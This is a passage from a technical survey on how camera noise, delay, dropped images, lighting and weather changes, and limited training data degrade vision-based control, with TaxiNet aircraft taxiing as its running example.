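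*SAVER* reports a closed-loop test that added independent Gaussian noise, with a mean of zero and a variance of 50, to the pixels of the reduced image. The paper doesn't give the brightness scale, but if it runs from 0 to 255, the standard deviation is about 7 levels, or less than 3% of the range. The aircraft started 5 metres from the line with its nose pointing 10 degrees off, and had to have at least a 90% probability of being within 1 metre of the line after taxiing 100 metres.

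It failed this requirement in 381 simulated runs. The band would have had to extend 1.9 metres on each side to contain 90% of the runs. With a sample this small, the true probability of staying inside the wider band could be as low as 80%. A second, more cautious method uses the worst result among 126 runs and gave a band of 2.25 metres.

With perfect readings, the aircraft would have been within about 5 centimetres of the line by that point. Julian and colleagues provide a more realistic comparison. In their 400 simulations without added noise, no aircraft was more than 1.015 metres from the line after 20 seconds. The comparison is rough because they used an earlier steering law and different starting positions.

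Independent errors in the readings are unlikely to explain deviations this large. They would need a standard deviation of about 4 metres per image to make one run in ten deviate by more than 1.9 metres, whereas a lasting bias of around 2 metres would be enough. The *SAVER* results don't include the network's readings, so they can't confirm that the noise had become a bias. The noise entered after the step that selects the brightest pixels, so the loss of contrast described above did not affect this test.

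### Delay

An image takes time to capture, send and process, and its age when the controller acts on it is called its staleness. An aircraft with its nose 10 degrees off the line drifts sideways at 0.87 metres per second, so an image 0.2 seconds old puts it 17 centimetres from its true position. This part of the error disappears once the aircraft stops drifting. Delay is dangerous mainly because it can prevent the aircraft from settling.

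When the aircraft weaves from side to side, a controller using an old image corrects the position the aircraft had a moment ago, so each correction arrives late. Engineers express this lateness as an angle called the phase lag, where one full weave is 360 degrees, or 2π radians. A delay of τ seconds adds a lag of ωτ radians to a weave of angular frequency ω. With enough lag, a correction meant to cancel the weave pushes in the same direction as the motion and sustains it.

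The delay margin is the delay at which this begins. For continuous steering, the response of TaxiNet's loop is

L(s) = (0.44 s + 0.0646) / s²,

where s stands for jω when the motion is a steady weave. The number 0.0646 is the cross-track coefficient of 0.74 times the 0.087 metres per second of drift that each degree of heading produces. The calculation then has two steps:

1. Find the frequency at which L has size one, so that the correction is as strong as the weave itself. This is ω = 0.462 radians per second, or one weave every 13.6 seconds.
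2. Find how much extra lag the loop can take at that frequency. This is 72 degrees, or 1.26 radians. Dividing by ω gives a delay margin of 1.26 / 0.462, or about 2.7 seconds.

The benchmark already uses some of this margin because, as Akinwande and colleagues note, it holds each steering command for one second. The command in force is therefore half a second old on average, which leaves about 2.2 seconds for any further delay. An extra delay of one second barely changes how quickly the aircraft settles. With an extra two seconds, the aircraft weaves with a period of 13 seconds and the weave takes about 24 seconds to halve in size, while with an extra three seconds the weave grows.

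The delay margin also depends on the steering law. Doubling the cross-track coefficient would halve the effect of a heading bias but reduce the margin for continuous steering from 2.7 to 2.1 seconds.

Other machines tolerate far less delay. In *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, Khalil and Kwon (2026) ran a simulated car at 30 kilometres per hour with its lane-keeping software on a remote computer. They added fixed delays to the video and, in two conditions, also to the commands sent back to the car, with 30 runs per condition. The software found the lane with conventional image processing, so the results show the effect of delay without errors from a learned model.

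| Added video delay | Added command delay | Runs completed | Cross-track error, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 0 ms | 100% | 2.3 m |
| 75 ms | 0 ms | 93% | 2.7 m |
| 150 ms | 0 ms | 50% | 3.9 m |
| 225 ms | 0 ms | 37% | 9.3 m |
| 150 ms | 75 ms | 30% | 4.6 m |
| 225 ms | 100 ms | 10% | 13.2 m |

Khalil and Kwon place the collapse between 150 and 225 milliseconds of added delay, the range in which completion falls below half, but their figures show the steepest drop between 75 and 150 milliseconds. The images were also older than the added delays alone would imply, because the video link already had a median delay of 62 milliseconds. The measured median was 211 milliseconds at the 150-millisecond setting and 287 at the 225-millisecond setting.

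The fifth row appears to show better tracking than the fourth, even though fewer cars finished. Khalil and Kwon attribute this to survivorship bias. They calculated tracking error only from completed runs, and the least stable cars had crashed. The two rows also support the linear theory, in which image delay and command delay add up. The measured delays total about 295 milliseconds in both rows, and of the 30 cars, 11 finished in the fourth row and 9 in the fifth.

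Speed explains only a small part of the difference between the car and TaxiNet. The taxiing aircraft travels about 13.7 metres in the time given by its delay margin, so the same steering law and wheelbase would still have a margin of 1.6 seconds at 30 kilometres per hour. The car used a different controller, which aimed at a point ahead on the lane, and it had to follow bends. Its failures began in the bends, where the lane's direction changes between the time an image is taken and the time it is used.

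Delay can also cause failure without any weaving when the machine has only one chance to act. In *Reflex* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a humanoid robot uses a camera on its torso to catch thrown boxes, which arrive about a second after release. The researchers delayed the camera input in simulation and compared a controller trained with delays of 20 to 60 milliseconds against one trained without them, using 640 throws per setting.

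| Added delay | Catches, trained with delay | Catches, trained without delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 88.4% | 80.8% |
| 40 ms | 83.0% | 71.7% |
| 80 ms | 60.9% | 50.8% |
| 120 ms | 32.3% | 27.0% |
| 160 ms | 19.7% | 11.1% |

Training with delay raised the catch rate at every delay tested, including zero. It did little to slow the decline, since both controllers lost close to 30 percentage points by 80 milliseconds. Each controller was trained only once, and repeated tests of the same controller differed by up to 6 points, so part of the gap between them may be due to chance.

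The delays are realistic. On the physical robot, Jia and colleagues measured a median of 69 milliseconds from camera exposure to the control step, using a separate object detector. Readings at least 80 milliseconds old misplaced the box by 0.6 to 0.7 metres. The controller's internal representation contained enough information to reduce that error to 0.33 metres, which is still about the length of the box.

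### Missing images

When no image arrives, a filter can use its motion model alone to carry its previous estimate forward. Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues (2004) derive this in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* by replacing the missing measurement with a dummy one and letting its noise variance grow without limit. The gain for that step falls to zero, so the filter keeps its prediction unchanged.

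TaxiNet as published has no filter, so a program that received no new image would have to hold its last steering command. If the aircraft is 5 metres from the centreline and its heading is 10 degrees off, that command is −8.1 degrees. An aircraft that holds this command crosses the centreline after a little over five seconds, still turning, and reaches the opposite edge of the runway after about eight. With a filter and a perfect model of motion, the controller would keep computing the right commands, and the aircraft would settle on the centreline without further images.

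Prediction can't correct for what the model leaves out. Suppose the wheels point half a degree away from the commanded angle. With correct readings, the aircraft settles 0.68 metres off the line. Without images, the error in the estimated heading grows by half a degree per second, and an aircraft that started on the line is 1.5 metres off it after about eight seconds and drifting increasingly fast.

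In an unstable system, such as a pole balanced on a cart, errors grow even if the model is exact. Sinopoli and colleagues asked how many measurements such a system can lose if each one arrives with probability λ, independently of the others. For a single quantity that multiplies by a at each step, the average squared error stays finite only if

λ > 1 − 1/a².

Each missed measurement multiplies the squared error by a², and a run of k misses has probability (1 − λ)^k. Long runs therefore make the average squared error keep growing unless (1 − λ)a² is below one, which sets the threshold. With a = 1.2, at least 31% of the measurements must arrive. In the published example, a has magnitude 1.25 and the threshold is 36%. The error in that simulation grew dramatically at an arrival rate of 30% but not at 40%.

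The error can still be large when the arrival rate is above the threshold. Sinopoli and colleagues also give upper and lower bounds on the average squared error of the filter's prediction. With a = 1.2 and both noise variances equal to 1, this error is 1.95 when every measurement arrives. It is between 3.6 and 5.8 when half arrive, and between 16 and 23 when 35% arrive.

For systems with several states, the formula uses the magnitude of the largest eigenvalue of A in place of a, and generally gives only a lower limit on the threshold. Regular sampling can be part of the reason, because if the state oscillates in step with the camera, successive images may keep showing the same part of it. Park and Sahai, in *Intermittent Kalman Filtering*, show that randomly varying the sampling times almost surely removes this problem and makes the formula exact.

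The assumption of independent losses matters more for a camera, because glare or a dirty lens tends to spoil many images in a row. *Kalman Filtering over Gilbert-Elliott Channels* (2014) analyses losses that come in bursts, with a failure rate that describes how often bursts start and a recovery rate that describes how quickly they end. For a given recovery rate, the error stays bounded only if the failure rate is below a critical value.

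In the scalar case, the chance that a burst of missing images continues for another step is one minus the recovery rate. By the argument about runs of misses, the recovery rate must therefore exceed 31% when a = 1.2 to keep the average squared error bounded. Suppose a camera delivers 90% of its images but loses the rest in bursts that average five images. Its recovery rate is only 20%, so the average squared error grows without limit. If the camera lost the same 10% of images independently, the error would stay bounded.

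These results also assume that the filter is told which measurements are missing, but a network like TaxiNet outputs two numbers for any picture, including a black one. If the camera freezes and keeps sending its last frame, the delay grows by one second every second and soon exceeds any delay margin.

### Persistence and the speed of the machine

The damage from all four kinds of error depends on how long the error lasts compared with how quickly the machine responds. A cross-track error that oscillates with a period of 60 seconds appears in the taxiing aircraft's motion at about 90% of its size. This falls to about 50% for a period of 20 seconds and about 18% for a period of 10 seconds. A machine that responds faster fully follows shorter errors, and if it is also unstable, missing measurements matter sooner.

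Driving more slowly helps against only some of these errors. Delays and dropouts last the same time at any speed, so halving the speed halves the distance the aircraft covers on old or missing information and doubles its delay margin. Random noise also averages out better at low speed, because the camera takes more pictures per metre. A permanent bias, however, shifts the aircraft by the same amount at any speed. Slowing down doesn't help with an error tied to one place either, such as a stretch of runway with confusing markings. The aircraft spends longer there but responds more slowly in the same proportion, so with continuous steering it follows the same path.

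## Sudden changes of light and weather

Light and weather can cause random noise, bias, delay and missing information. Darkness makes an image noisy, a drop on the lens can bias many images in a row, a long exposure delays each image slightly, and glare can erase the part of the scene that the machine needs. A sudden change leaves the camera and the filter no time to adjust, although some machines recover by themselves once normal conditions return.

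### What happens to the image

A camera measures light by collecting photons, which arrive at random. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the count typically varies by √N, so the relative noise is 1/√N. This is 1% for 10,000 photons and 10% for 100.

Because TaxiNet's preprocessing keeps only the brightest pixels, photon noise makes the centreline stand out less. At 100 photons per pixel, plain asphalt appears about 20% too bright. If paint reflects twice as much light as asphalt, the centreline loses about a fifth of its contrast.

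A camera can compensate for low light in three ways, each with a side effect. A higher ISO (the sensor's sensitivity) can add noise, a slower shutter adds motion blur, and a wider aperture keeps less of the scene in focus (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024, *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*).

Hefny, Dantu and Ko (2026), in *SLAM Adversarial Lab*, calculate motion blur from the distance that the camera travels while the shutter is open:

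ΔZ = (s / 3.6) × (e / 1000),

where s is the speed in kilometres per hour, e the exposure time in milliseconds and ΔZ the distance in metres. At 50 kilometres per hour and 50 milliseconds, the camera travels 0.69 metres during one picture. Forward motion smears each point away from the spot in the image towards which the camera is moving. For a lane marking parallel to the motion, the smear runs along the marking and leaves its edges sharp. Turning does more harm to lane keeping because it smears the marking sideways.

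Each pixel also has a maximum reading, and in glare both paint and asphalt can reach it. No later processing can then restore the difference between them. Sunlight reflected off wet asphalt can be as bright as paint, which is a problem for a network that takes in only the brightest pixels. Cars with driver-assistance systems switched on have crashed in glare and in fog.

Fog follows a simple law, which Hefny and colleagues use to add it to clear images:

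I(x) = J(x) t(x) + A (1 − t(x)), with t(x) = exp(−β d(x)).

Here I is the brightness of pixel x in fog, J its brightness in clear air, A the brightness of the fog itself and d the distance to the object. The coefficient β describes how much light the fog removes per metre. A fraction t of the object's light gets through, and light scattered by the fog replaces the rest. The fog adds the same amount of light to two surfaces at the same distance, so the difference in their brightness is multiplied by t.

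Hefny and colleagues set β to 3.912 / V, where V is the visibility in metres, defined as the distance at which 2% of the contrast remains. With a visibility of 100 metres, β is 0.039 per metre, and an object 50 metres away keeps 14% of its contrast. Another common definition uses 5%, which lowers β to about 0.03 per metre and leaves the same object with 22% of its contrast. Tests that report the same visibility may therefore have used different fog densities.

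Fog first hides the far part of the centreline, which mainly shows the aircraft's heading. The near part mainly shows how far the aircraft is from the line. Suppose a program estimates both by measuring the direction to the line at points 10 and 100 metres ahead, with the same small error at each. If fog forces it to use points at 10 and 20 metres instead, the error in its heading estimate doubles and the error in its estimated distance from the line grows by 80%.

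In rain, distant drops act like a thin fog and nearby drops appear as streaks. The streaks move from one image to the next, so their effects partly average out. Drops and dirt on the lens stay in place and can cause the same error repeatedly. Snow fills the air with flakes and may also cover the markings, hiding them from any camera.

A shadow darkens part of the scene and adds an edge that a network could mistake for the border of a painted line. A cloud's shadow may affect only a few images, fewer than the aircraft's own shadow does.

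### Why suddenness matters

Automatic exposure uses the brightness of earlier images to set the exposure of the next one, so it lags behind a sudden change in light. Suppose a car enters a tunnel that is 64 times darker than the road outside, a difference of six stops (halvings of the light). If the camera corrects 20% of the remaining difference with each frame, it needs nine frames to get within one stop. At 30 frames per second this takes 0.3 seconds, in which a car at 90 kilometres per hour travels 7.5 metres. At the exit, the same lag makes the images too bright.

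For the taxiing aircraft, which uses one image per second, this lag would spoil at most one image and barely change its path.

A filter with fixed noise statistics has a similar problem. When the noise variance rises from 1 to 5 in the scalar example, the first noisy image causes 87% of the total increase in the Kalman filter's error. Measuring the new noise takes much longer, because a variance estimate from n independent, normally distributed errors is typically off by a fraction √(2/n), or about 32% after 20 images. At dusk the noise grows slowly enough for a filter to keep re-estimating it, but at a tunnel mouth most of the increase in error comes before the filter has enough data to do so.

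Systems that track their own movement can lose their position altogether. Visual odometry estimates how far the camera has moved between images and adds up these movements. SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping) also builds a map and uses it to correct the position. Many of these systems match small distinctive patches, called features, from one image to the next, and a sudden change of light can make the same patch look different.

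In the middle of one run in *CAVERS* (2026), a dataset from a natural cave, slight movements of a headlight changed the lighting abruptly for about one second. ORB-SLAM3, a widely used SLAM system, lost track of its position when it used only the camera and never recovered. With an inertial sensor added, which measures acceleration and rotation, it completed the run but drifted excessively. This is a single run, but it shows that a brief lighting change can cause errors that last far longer than the change itself.

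*OTPL-VIO* (2026) reports that ORB-SLAM3 often fails on UMA-VI, another dataset with changing light. Learned features tolerate light changes better, but points near the edges of objects still become less stable when the change is abrupt. This can also disrupt systems that track lines, because some of them match lines using nearby points. UMA-VI provides true positions only at the start and end of each run, so its scores don't show how large the error was while the light was changing.

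### Finding a position on a daytime map

A vehicle that compares its camera image with a stored map faces a change of light whenever it drives at a different time of day from when the map was made. The usual test is Aachen Day-Night, a set of photographs of a German city. According to *LiftFeat* (2025), version 1.1 has a map of 6,697 daytime images, and programs must locate 824 other day photographs and 191 night photographs on it. An earlier version had only 98 night photographs.

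The table gives the percentage of photographs that each method located within two limits. Active Search is an older method, and the others use learned features or matching. The first two rows come from *R-SCoRe* (2025), the third from *RIPE++* (2026) and the last from *Improving Local Feature Matching by Entropy-inspired Scale Adaptability and Flow-endowed Local Consistency* (2026).

| Method | Night photographs | Within 0.25 m and 2°: day | Within 0.25 m and 2°: night | Within 5 m and 10°: day | Within 5 m and 10°: night |
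|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active Search | 98 | 85.3 | 39.8 | 97.9 | 64.3 |
| HLoc | 98 | 89.6 | 86.7 | 98.8 | 100 |
| ALIKED | 191 | 85.5 | 66.0 | 95.8 | 92.7 |
| DKM | 191 | 89.7 | 77.0 | 99.2 | 99.5 |

Active Search failed on a third of the night photographs, even with an error of 5 metres allowed. The newer methods nearly always find the right part of the city at night, but ALIKED and DKM still lose precision. HLoc's small drop at the strict limit equals about three photographs and could be due to chance.

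The paper with the DKM result calls the benchmark highly saturated, meaning it leaves little room for improvement. But 23% of DKM's night estimates miss the strict limit, which is still poor for steering. A moving vehicle could use its previous position to reject some of these errors, which isn't possible with separate photographs.

*RIPE++* replaced 20% of its training data with pairs of day and night images. Its method then located night photographs clearly better and day photographs slightly worse. The paper attributes the daytime loss to having fewer daytime pairs left in the training set.

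### Weather and SLAM

Hefny and colleagues added bad weather to recorded images and measured how far SLAM systems strayed from the true path. The table gives the typical position error in metres over 200 frames of a drive from the KITTI dataset, averaged over three runs. ORB-SLAM3 used two cameras, while the newer systems S3PO-GS and GigaSLAM used one each.

| Condition | ORB-SLAM3 | S3PO-GS | GigaSLAM |
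|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.13 | 1.10 | 0.27 |
| Rain, 200 mm per hour | 0.17 | 1.35 | 0.79 |
| Heavily soiled lens | 0.13 | 1.46 | 0.28 |
| Rain of 200 mm per hour with severe motion blur | 0.36 | 3.51 | 8.19 |
| Night with fog, 10 m visibility | Lost track | 8.54 | 3.15 |

Combinations of conditions did the most harm. Lens dirt hardly affected ORB-SLAM3 in this test, but the same amount raised its error from 1 to 6 centimetres in an indoor test.

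Failure can also be abrupt. In the night images, ORB-SLAM3's error rose from 0.30 metres to 28 metres when visibility fell from 24 metres to 21. By the fog law, that drop in visibility reduces the remaining contrast of an object 10 metres away only from 20% to 16%. The image worsens gradually, but a SLAM system needs a minimum number of matching features, so a slightly worse image can make it fail. Tests at a few widely spaced settings could easily miss such a threshold.

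Learned features sometimes fail more gradually in rain than hand-designed ones. Hefny and colleagues measured how many consecutive frames each feature could be followed for. ORB features, the hand-designed kind that ORB-SLAM3 uses, lasted an average of 8.2 frames in clear images and 8.1 in rain of 50 millimetres per hour, but matching failed completely at 200 millimetres per hour. At that rate, the average for SuperPoint, a learned alternative, fell from 7.9 to 5.2 frames.

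These tests use recorded drives, so a wrong estimate never changes the next image. The night scenes come from an image-translation network that converts each daytime frame separately. This can add flicker that real night footage wouldn't have, which may account for some of the errors.

### Edited pixels and real light

Baek and colleagues tested whether edited images are a good substitute for real changes of light. They displayed 2,000 pictures on a screen in a dark room and photographed them with the ceiling lamps on and off and with many camera settings. The dataset, ImageNet-ES, contains 202,000 photographs. They then measured how often image classifiers named the object correctly.

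ResNet-50, a common classifier, correctly identified 86.3% of the original pictures but only 32.2% of the photographs taken with automatic exposure. The best manual setting raised this to 80.1%. DINOv2-g, the largest model tested, scored 94.7% on the originals and 84.3% with automatic exposure. Automatic exposure is designed to produce pictures that look good to people, which may not suit a network, so better camera settings can help as much as a larger model.

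Training on edited images gave little protection against the real changes. Baek and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with advanced digital edits, which raised its accuracy on artificially corrupted images from 51.7% to 57.4%, but its accuracy on ImageNet-ES fell slightly, from 50.4% to 49.1%. When they replaced half of the training images with real photographs from the dataset and used only ordinary cropping, resizing and flipping, accuracy on ImageNet-ES rose from 49.6% to 55.8%. A network that does well in simulated fog or darkness may therefore still do badly in real fog or darkness.

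Turning the lamps off changed accuracy by only 2.4 to 4.4 percentage points with automatic exposure, but by up to 18.2 points with a fixed setting. These figures probably understate the effect of darkness outdoors, because a screen, unlike a road, produces its own light. The experiment also involved no movement or position estimates, so it can't show how much steering would worsen.

### TaxiNet in bright and dark images

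In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) ran Boeing's version of TaxiNet on 11,108 images. They sorted the heading into three classes and counted how often the network chose the right one, which was 70% of the time. To calculate the aircraft's safety from these counts, they assumed that the mix of images would stay the same in operation.

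In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) split Boeing's images into bright and dark ones. The network chose the right heading class for 91.25% of the bright images and 53.87% of the dark ones, so its overall accuracy described neither condition well.

Most errors in the dark put the heading in the same wrong class, which is closer to a bias than to random noise. For dark images with the aircraft on the centreline and pointing straight ahead, the published extract lists 499 correct readings and 648 wrong ones, of which 621 fall in that class. For bright images, it lists 964 correct readings and 92 wrong ones.

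Watson and colleagues then replaced the camera and network with these error frequencies and calculated the probability that the aircraft would stray too far from the centreline. Each run had two halves of 20 steps, and the light could change between the halves. The table gives the worst-case probability for three kinds of start.

| Light in the two halves | Centred and straight | Near the centre | Far right |
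|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% | 9.9% | 21.5% |
| Bright, dark | 32.3% | 37.1% | 45.2% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% | 57.0% | 45.5% |
| Dark, dark | 55.1% | 69.4% | 61.3% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% | 46.2% | 39.9% |

Each column is for an aircraft with at least a 90% chance of the stated start, and the calculation assigns the remaining 10% to the worst possible start. That 10% accounts for most of the 3% failure figure in bright light. The published figures imply that an aircraft certain to start centred and straight would fail at most about 1% of the time in bright light, but 50 to 54% of the time in the dark.

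The pooled model greatly overestimates the danger in bright light and underestimates it in the dark. An engineer who saw only its 31% figure would know the system was unsafe but not that darkness was the main reason.

The calculation draws each reading independently, whereas real errors tend to repeat from one image to the next. It also changes the light instantly, with no exposure lag. The dark images may differ from the bright ones in other ways, such as where on the taxiway they were taken, so darkness may not explain the whole gap.

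### Morning and night on the same runway

Darkness can also make taxiing safer. In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) calculated which starting positions and headings eventually take the simulated aircraft off the runway, both in morning light and at 9 p.m. They rendered an image for each point on a grid of about a million combinations of cross-track position, distance along the runway and heading. They then ran the network on each image and used the resulting commands to work out where every start would lead.

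When the aircraft started 110 metres along the runway, the unsafe region at the lower right of the plots was larger in the morning than at night. In one case from that region, the network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline, and the aircraft followed it off the runway. At night the marking was too dark to mislead the network, and the aircraft taxied safely.

Two further tests support this explanation. When the researchers covered the marking in the morning images with a patch the colour of the runway, the aircraft stayed on the runway. They also varied the brightness of only the marking in a night image, and the network's cross-track error fell as the marking grew darker.

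The opposite happened 190 metres along the runway. When the aircraft started near the left edge at night, the centreline was too dim for the network and the aircraft left the runway. From the same start in the morning, it taxied safely. The effect of darkness therefore depends on which markings it hides. A larger noise covariance R can't represent this, because it can only make readings less reliable, while darkness can also improve them.

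Such failures are easy to miss. A random search needed 145 simulated runs on average to find the misleading marking once.

*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) extended the study to morning, evening and night, with clear and overcast skies. On the same runway, night again made some starts safer and others more dangerous. Morning and evening gave similar results, even though the aircraft's shadow was in view in the evening. Clouds also made little difference. The paper attributes this to the averaging step before the network, which reduces colour differences but keeps the lane markings visible.

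That step may also help explain why darkness did so much more harm in Watson and colleagues' study, where Boeing's network takes in full colour images instead of a small grey grid. The two studies used different images and different measures of safety, so we can't determine the cause by comparing them. Neither reachability study changed the light during a run.

### When the error corrects itself

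Some systems do recover from sudden changes. Bateux, Marchand and colleagues (2017), in *Visual Servoing from Deep Neural Networks*, mounted a camera on a robot and had the robot return to the position where a reference picture was taken. From each new image, a network estimated the remaining distance and rotation, and the robot moved to reduce them. The robot started about 26 centimetres from the goal.

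While the robot moved, the researchers varied the light from three lamps independently and placed objects in front of the scene. Twice, a hand briefly covered most of the view. The position error peaked at 10 centimetres, but the robot kept converging after each disturbance and finished less than a millimetre from the goal once conditions were normal again.

The robot recovered because it calculated its position afresh from each image. In simplified form, its distance from the goal, e, follows

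e(t+1) = (1 − λ) e(t) − λ v(t),

where v is the perception error and λ the fraction of the measured distance that the robot corrects at each step. Once v returns to zero, e shrinks by the same factor at every step, whatever caused it. Visual odometry has no such correction. It adds each movement to the last position, so one wrong step stays in the total until the system recognises a known place.

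TaxiNet also estimates the aircraft's position from each image independently. In its linearised equations, a 1-metre error lasting five images leaves the aircraft only 14 centimetres from the line ten seconds after the error ends.

But the robot's task was easier than driving. Bateux and colleagues trained the network on 11,000 artificial views of the same flat scene, including simulated lighting changes and objects blocking the view, so the disturbances it faced resembled its training data. The robot could also drift 10 centimetres without hitting anything. A car may leave its lane before the light returns to normal, or reach a place where its images are no longer usable.

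Feedback can't correct a perception error that persists. The aircraft that followed the side marking in the morning kept receiving new images, but as long as the network mistook the marking for the centreline, each correction steered the aircraft towards the edge.

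## Limited training data

Bateux and colleagues trained their robot on disturbances like those it later encountered, but many training sets have gaps. Engineers may photograph the scene from too few positions, so the network's errors grow as the machine moves away from those positions. They may cover too few kinds of light, weather and scenery, so the network can be wrong even at familiar positions. They may also hold back too few test images to measure the network's errors, so a filter gets the wrong noise covariance R even if the network works well.

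### How far a machine can stray from its training positions

Dean and colleagues derived a condition under which a machine stays close enough to its training positions for its camera readings to remain usable. They assume that the image depends only on the machine's state x, as it would in constant light. The perception error is then a function of the state, e(x). At every training point x_d its size is at most R₀, and within a distance r of that point it changes by at most S per unit of distance. S is called the slope bound, and together these assumptions give

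|e(x)| ≤ R₀ + S |x − x_d|.

The safe region contains every state where this sum stays within a chosen limit. If R₀ is 0.05 metres, S is 0.2 and the limit is 0.15 metres, the region extends 0.5 metres from each training point.

The bound helps only if the machine stays near the training points, which in turn depends on the perception errors. Let n be the planned deviation, the largest distance from the training points that the machine would reach with perfect perception. Let G be the loop gain, the largest extra deviation that perception errors can cause if none of them exceeds one unit, whatever order they come in. The largest deviation D and the largest perception error E then limit each other:

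D ≤ n + G E

E ≤ R₀ + S D

Substituting one into the other gives

D ≤ (n + G R₀) / (1 − S G)

E ≤ (R₀ + S n) / (1 − S G),

as long as S G is below one. The slope bound holds only within the distance r, so D must not exceed r either. Solving for G turns this into the condition

G ≤ (1 − n/r) / (S + R₀/r).

Each state depends only on earlier errors, so the argument can use the size of the errors to bound the machine's distance from the training points, and that distance to bound the errors, without being circular. If the machine has been within D of the training points so far, its errors have been at most R₀ + S D, and errors of that size cannot push it further than D from those points at the next step.

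If S = 0.2, r = 1 metre, R₀ = 0.05 metres and the planned deviation is 0.3 metres, the loop gain can be at most 0.7 / 0.25 = 2.8.

| Loop gain G | Largest deviation | Largest perception error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 m | 0.14 m |
| 2 | 0.67 m | 0.18 m |
| 2.5 | 0.85 m | 0.22 m |
| 2.8 | 1.00 m | 0.25 m |

Above 2.8 there is no guarantee, although the machine may still work. The 2019 preprint prints the error bound with n in place of S n, which would give 0.58 metres instead of 0.18 at a gain of 2. The proof supports the 0.18 figure. The printed bound is still valid when S is at most one, but looser than necessary.

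If TaxiNet's heading readings are correct, the linearised equations show that errors of up to 1 metre in its cross-track readings can move the aircraft by at most about 1 metre, so G is about 1. To meet the condition, S must therefore be below 1, so the cross-track reading error must grow by less than a metre for each metre the aircraft moves sideways. If it grew by a full metre, the network could output the same number wherever the aircraft was, and the steering law could not correct the aircraft's position.

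Dean and colleagues show that this guarantee can't be loosened in general, although guarantees of this kind are often too cautious. If a constant error is the most harmful kind for a loop, as it is for TaxiNet, then some error function with slope S will stop the machine from settling once G reaches 1/S. A real network's errors may be less harmful than this worst case.

The condition can also guide controller design. The planned deviation includes the distance from the route to the training points and the machine's lag behind a moving target, so fast changes of target leave less room for perception errors. A controller that reacts weakly to the camera has a smaller G but generally follows the target less closely, much like the filters that trade accuracy for lower sensitivity.

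### The number of images needed

To estimate S, Dean and colleagues take more images on a grid around each training point and use the steepest change in error that they find, Ŝ. The true slope could be steeper between grid points, so they add a margin:

S ≤ Ŝ (1 + ε/τ) + L ε/τ.

Here ε is the grid spacing, L limits the slope between any two nearby states, and τ is the minimum distance from the training point at which the steepest slope occurs. With Ŝ = 0.2, ε = 0.01, τ = 0.1 and L = 0.3, the bound on S is 0.25. In the worked case, this bound would lower the permitted loop gain from 2.8 to 2.3. L and τ are assumptions about the error function, so the reliability of the guarantee depends on how well the engineer guesses them.

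The grid needs (r/ε)^d images around each training point, where d is the number of quantities in the state. This number doesn't depend on how many pixels each image has. With r = 1 and ε = 0.01, it is 100 images for one quantity, 10,000 for two and a million for three. The million images that Chakraborty and Bansal rendered for TaxiNet covered three quantities. Time of day, cloud and rain would add three more dimensions, and even ten values of each would multiply the number of images by a thousand.

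In CARLA, Dean and colleagues compared a small convolutional network with a map-matching method based on ORB-SLAM. The network needed about 30,000 training images to cover the surroundings of one fixed route, while the map-matching method used about 200 images from a single drive. Map matching needs fewer images because it calculates the camera's position from the geometry of matched features, whereas the network must learn how images relate to position from examples.

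Each controller then drove the simulated vehicle in 200 trials. The robust controllers, designed with the condition on G, kept the vehicle within a bounded distance of the training data. Standard controllers, which ignored the growth of errors with distance from the data, drove the vehicle away from it until perception failed. Map matching can break the smoothness assumption, because its error jumps when it matches the wrong features, but no such failure occurred with the robust controller. The vehicle had very simple dynamics and moved independently along two axes, so the test is better evidence about perception than about driving a car.

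Dean and Recht (2020), in *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control*, calculated how performance improves with the number of training images. A certainty-equivalent controller treats the learned reading as exact, as the published TaxiNet steering law does. For their analysis they used a simple perception map that finds the training images most similar to the new one and averages their recorded positions. Averaging over a wider range of images reduces the noise in those positions but brings in images from further away. With the best compromise, the extra cost compared with perfect perception is at most proportional to

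T^(−1/(p+4)),

apart from a logarithmic factor, where T is the number of training images and p the number of measured quantities. To halve this bound, engineers need 2^(p+4) times as many images. That is 32 times as many for one quantity, 64 for two and 1,024 for six, such as a drone's position and orientation in space.

This is an upper limit for a method that assumes little more than smoothness, so a network or a map with built-in geometry may learn faster. The result is optimistic in other respects, because it assumes that engineers can drive the machine evenly over the whole operating region while it carries a second position sensor, and that every position produces a different image.

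The bounds cover the largest error because a small average error isn't enough to keep a machine stable. Dean and Recht give the example of an unstable machine whose readings are correct everywhere in an interval except at one point, where the reading is zero, so the average error over the interval is zero. But if the target takes the machine through that point, the one wrong reading can send it to the edge of the interval. Beyond the edge the reading is always zero, so the controller stops correcting the motion and the machine keeps moving farther away.

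Their simulations show the same failure with rendered images. A drone with a downward-facing camera collected 2,000 training images while flying circles with radii of 35 to 45 metres. It then followed an ellipse that came within 38 metres of the centre, but failed on one that came within 32 metres. The second route went only 3 metres inside the sampled ring, but the errors grew and the drone strayed further. It briefly got usable readings again but did not recover.

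A simulated car failed even though its planned route stayed inside the area covered by its training images. The images covered the positions well but included only a few headings at each one, and the camera's view depended on both. SLAM, which kept adding new images to its map, did not have this problem. A plot of training positions can therefore look complete even when many headings are missing.

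### A new controller brings new images

When engineers collect images with one controller and then install another, the new controller takes the machine to different places, so the camera's images come from a new distribution even if the scene and the light stay the same. An error rate measured with the old controller may no longer be accurate.

Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, studied this with a four-legged robot that had to cross a room without hitting chairs. A pre-trained network draws a box around each chair it detects, and a planner finds a path around the boxes. To allow for errors, the researchers enlarged every box by a fixed margin chosen with conformal prediction. In its basic form, this method measures the margin needed in each of N test cases, sorts the results from smallest to largest, and takes the value at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.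 A new case of the same kind needs a larger margin with probability at most ε.

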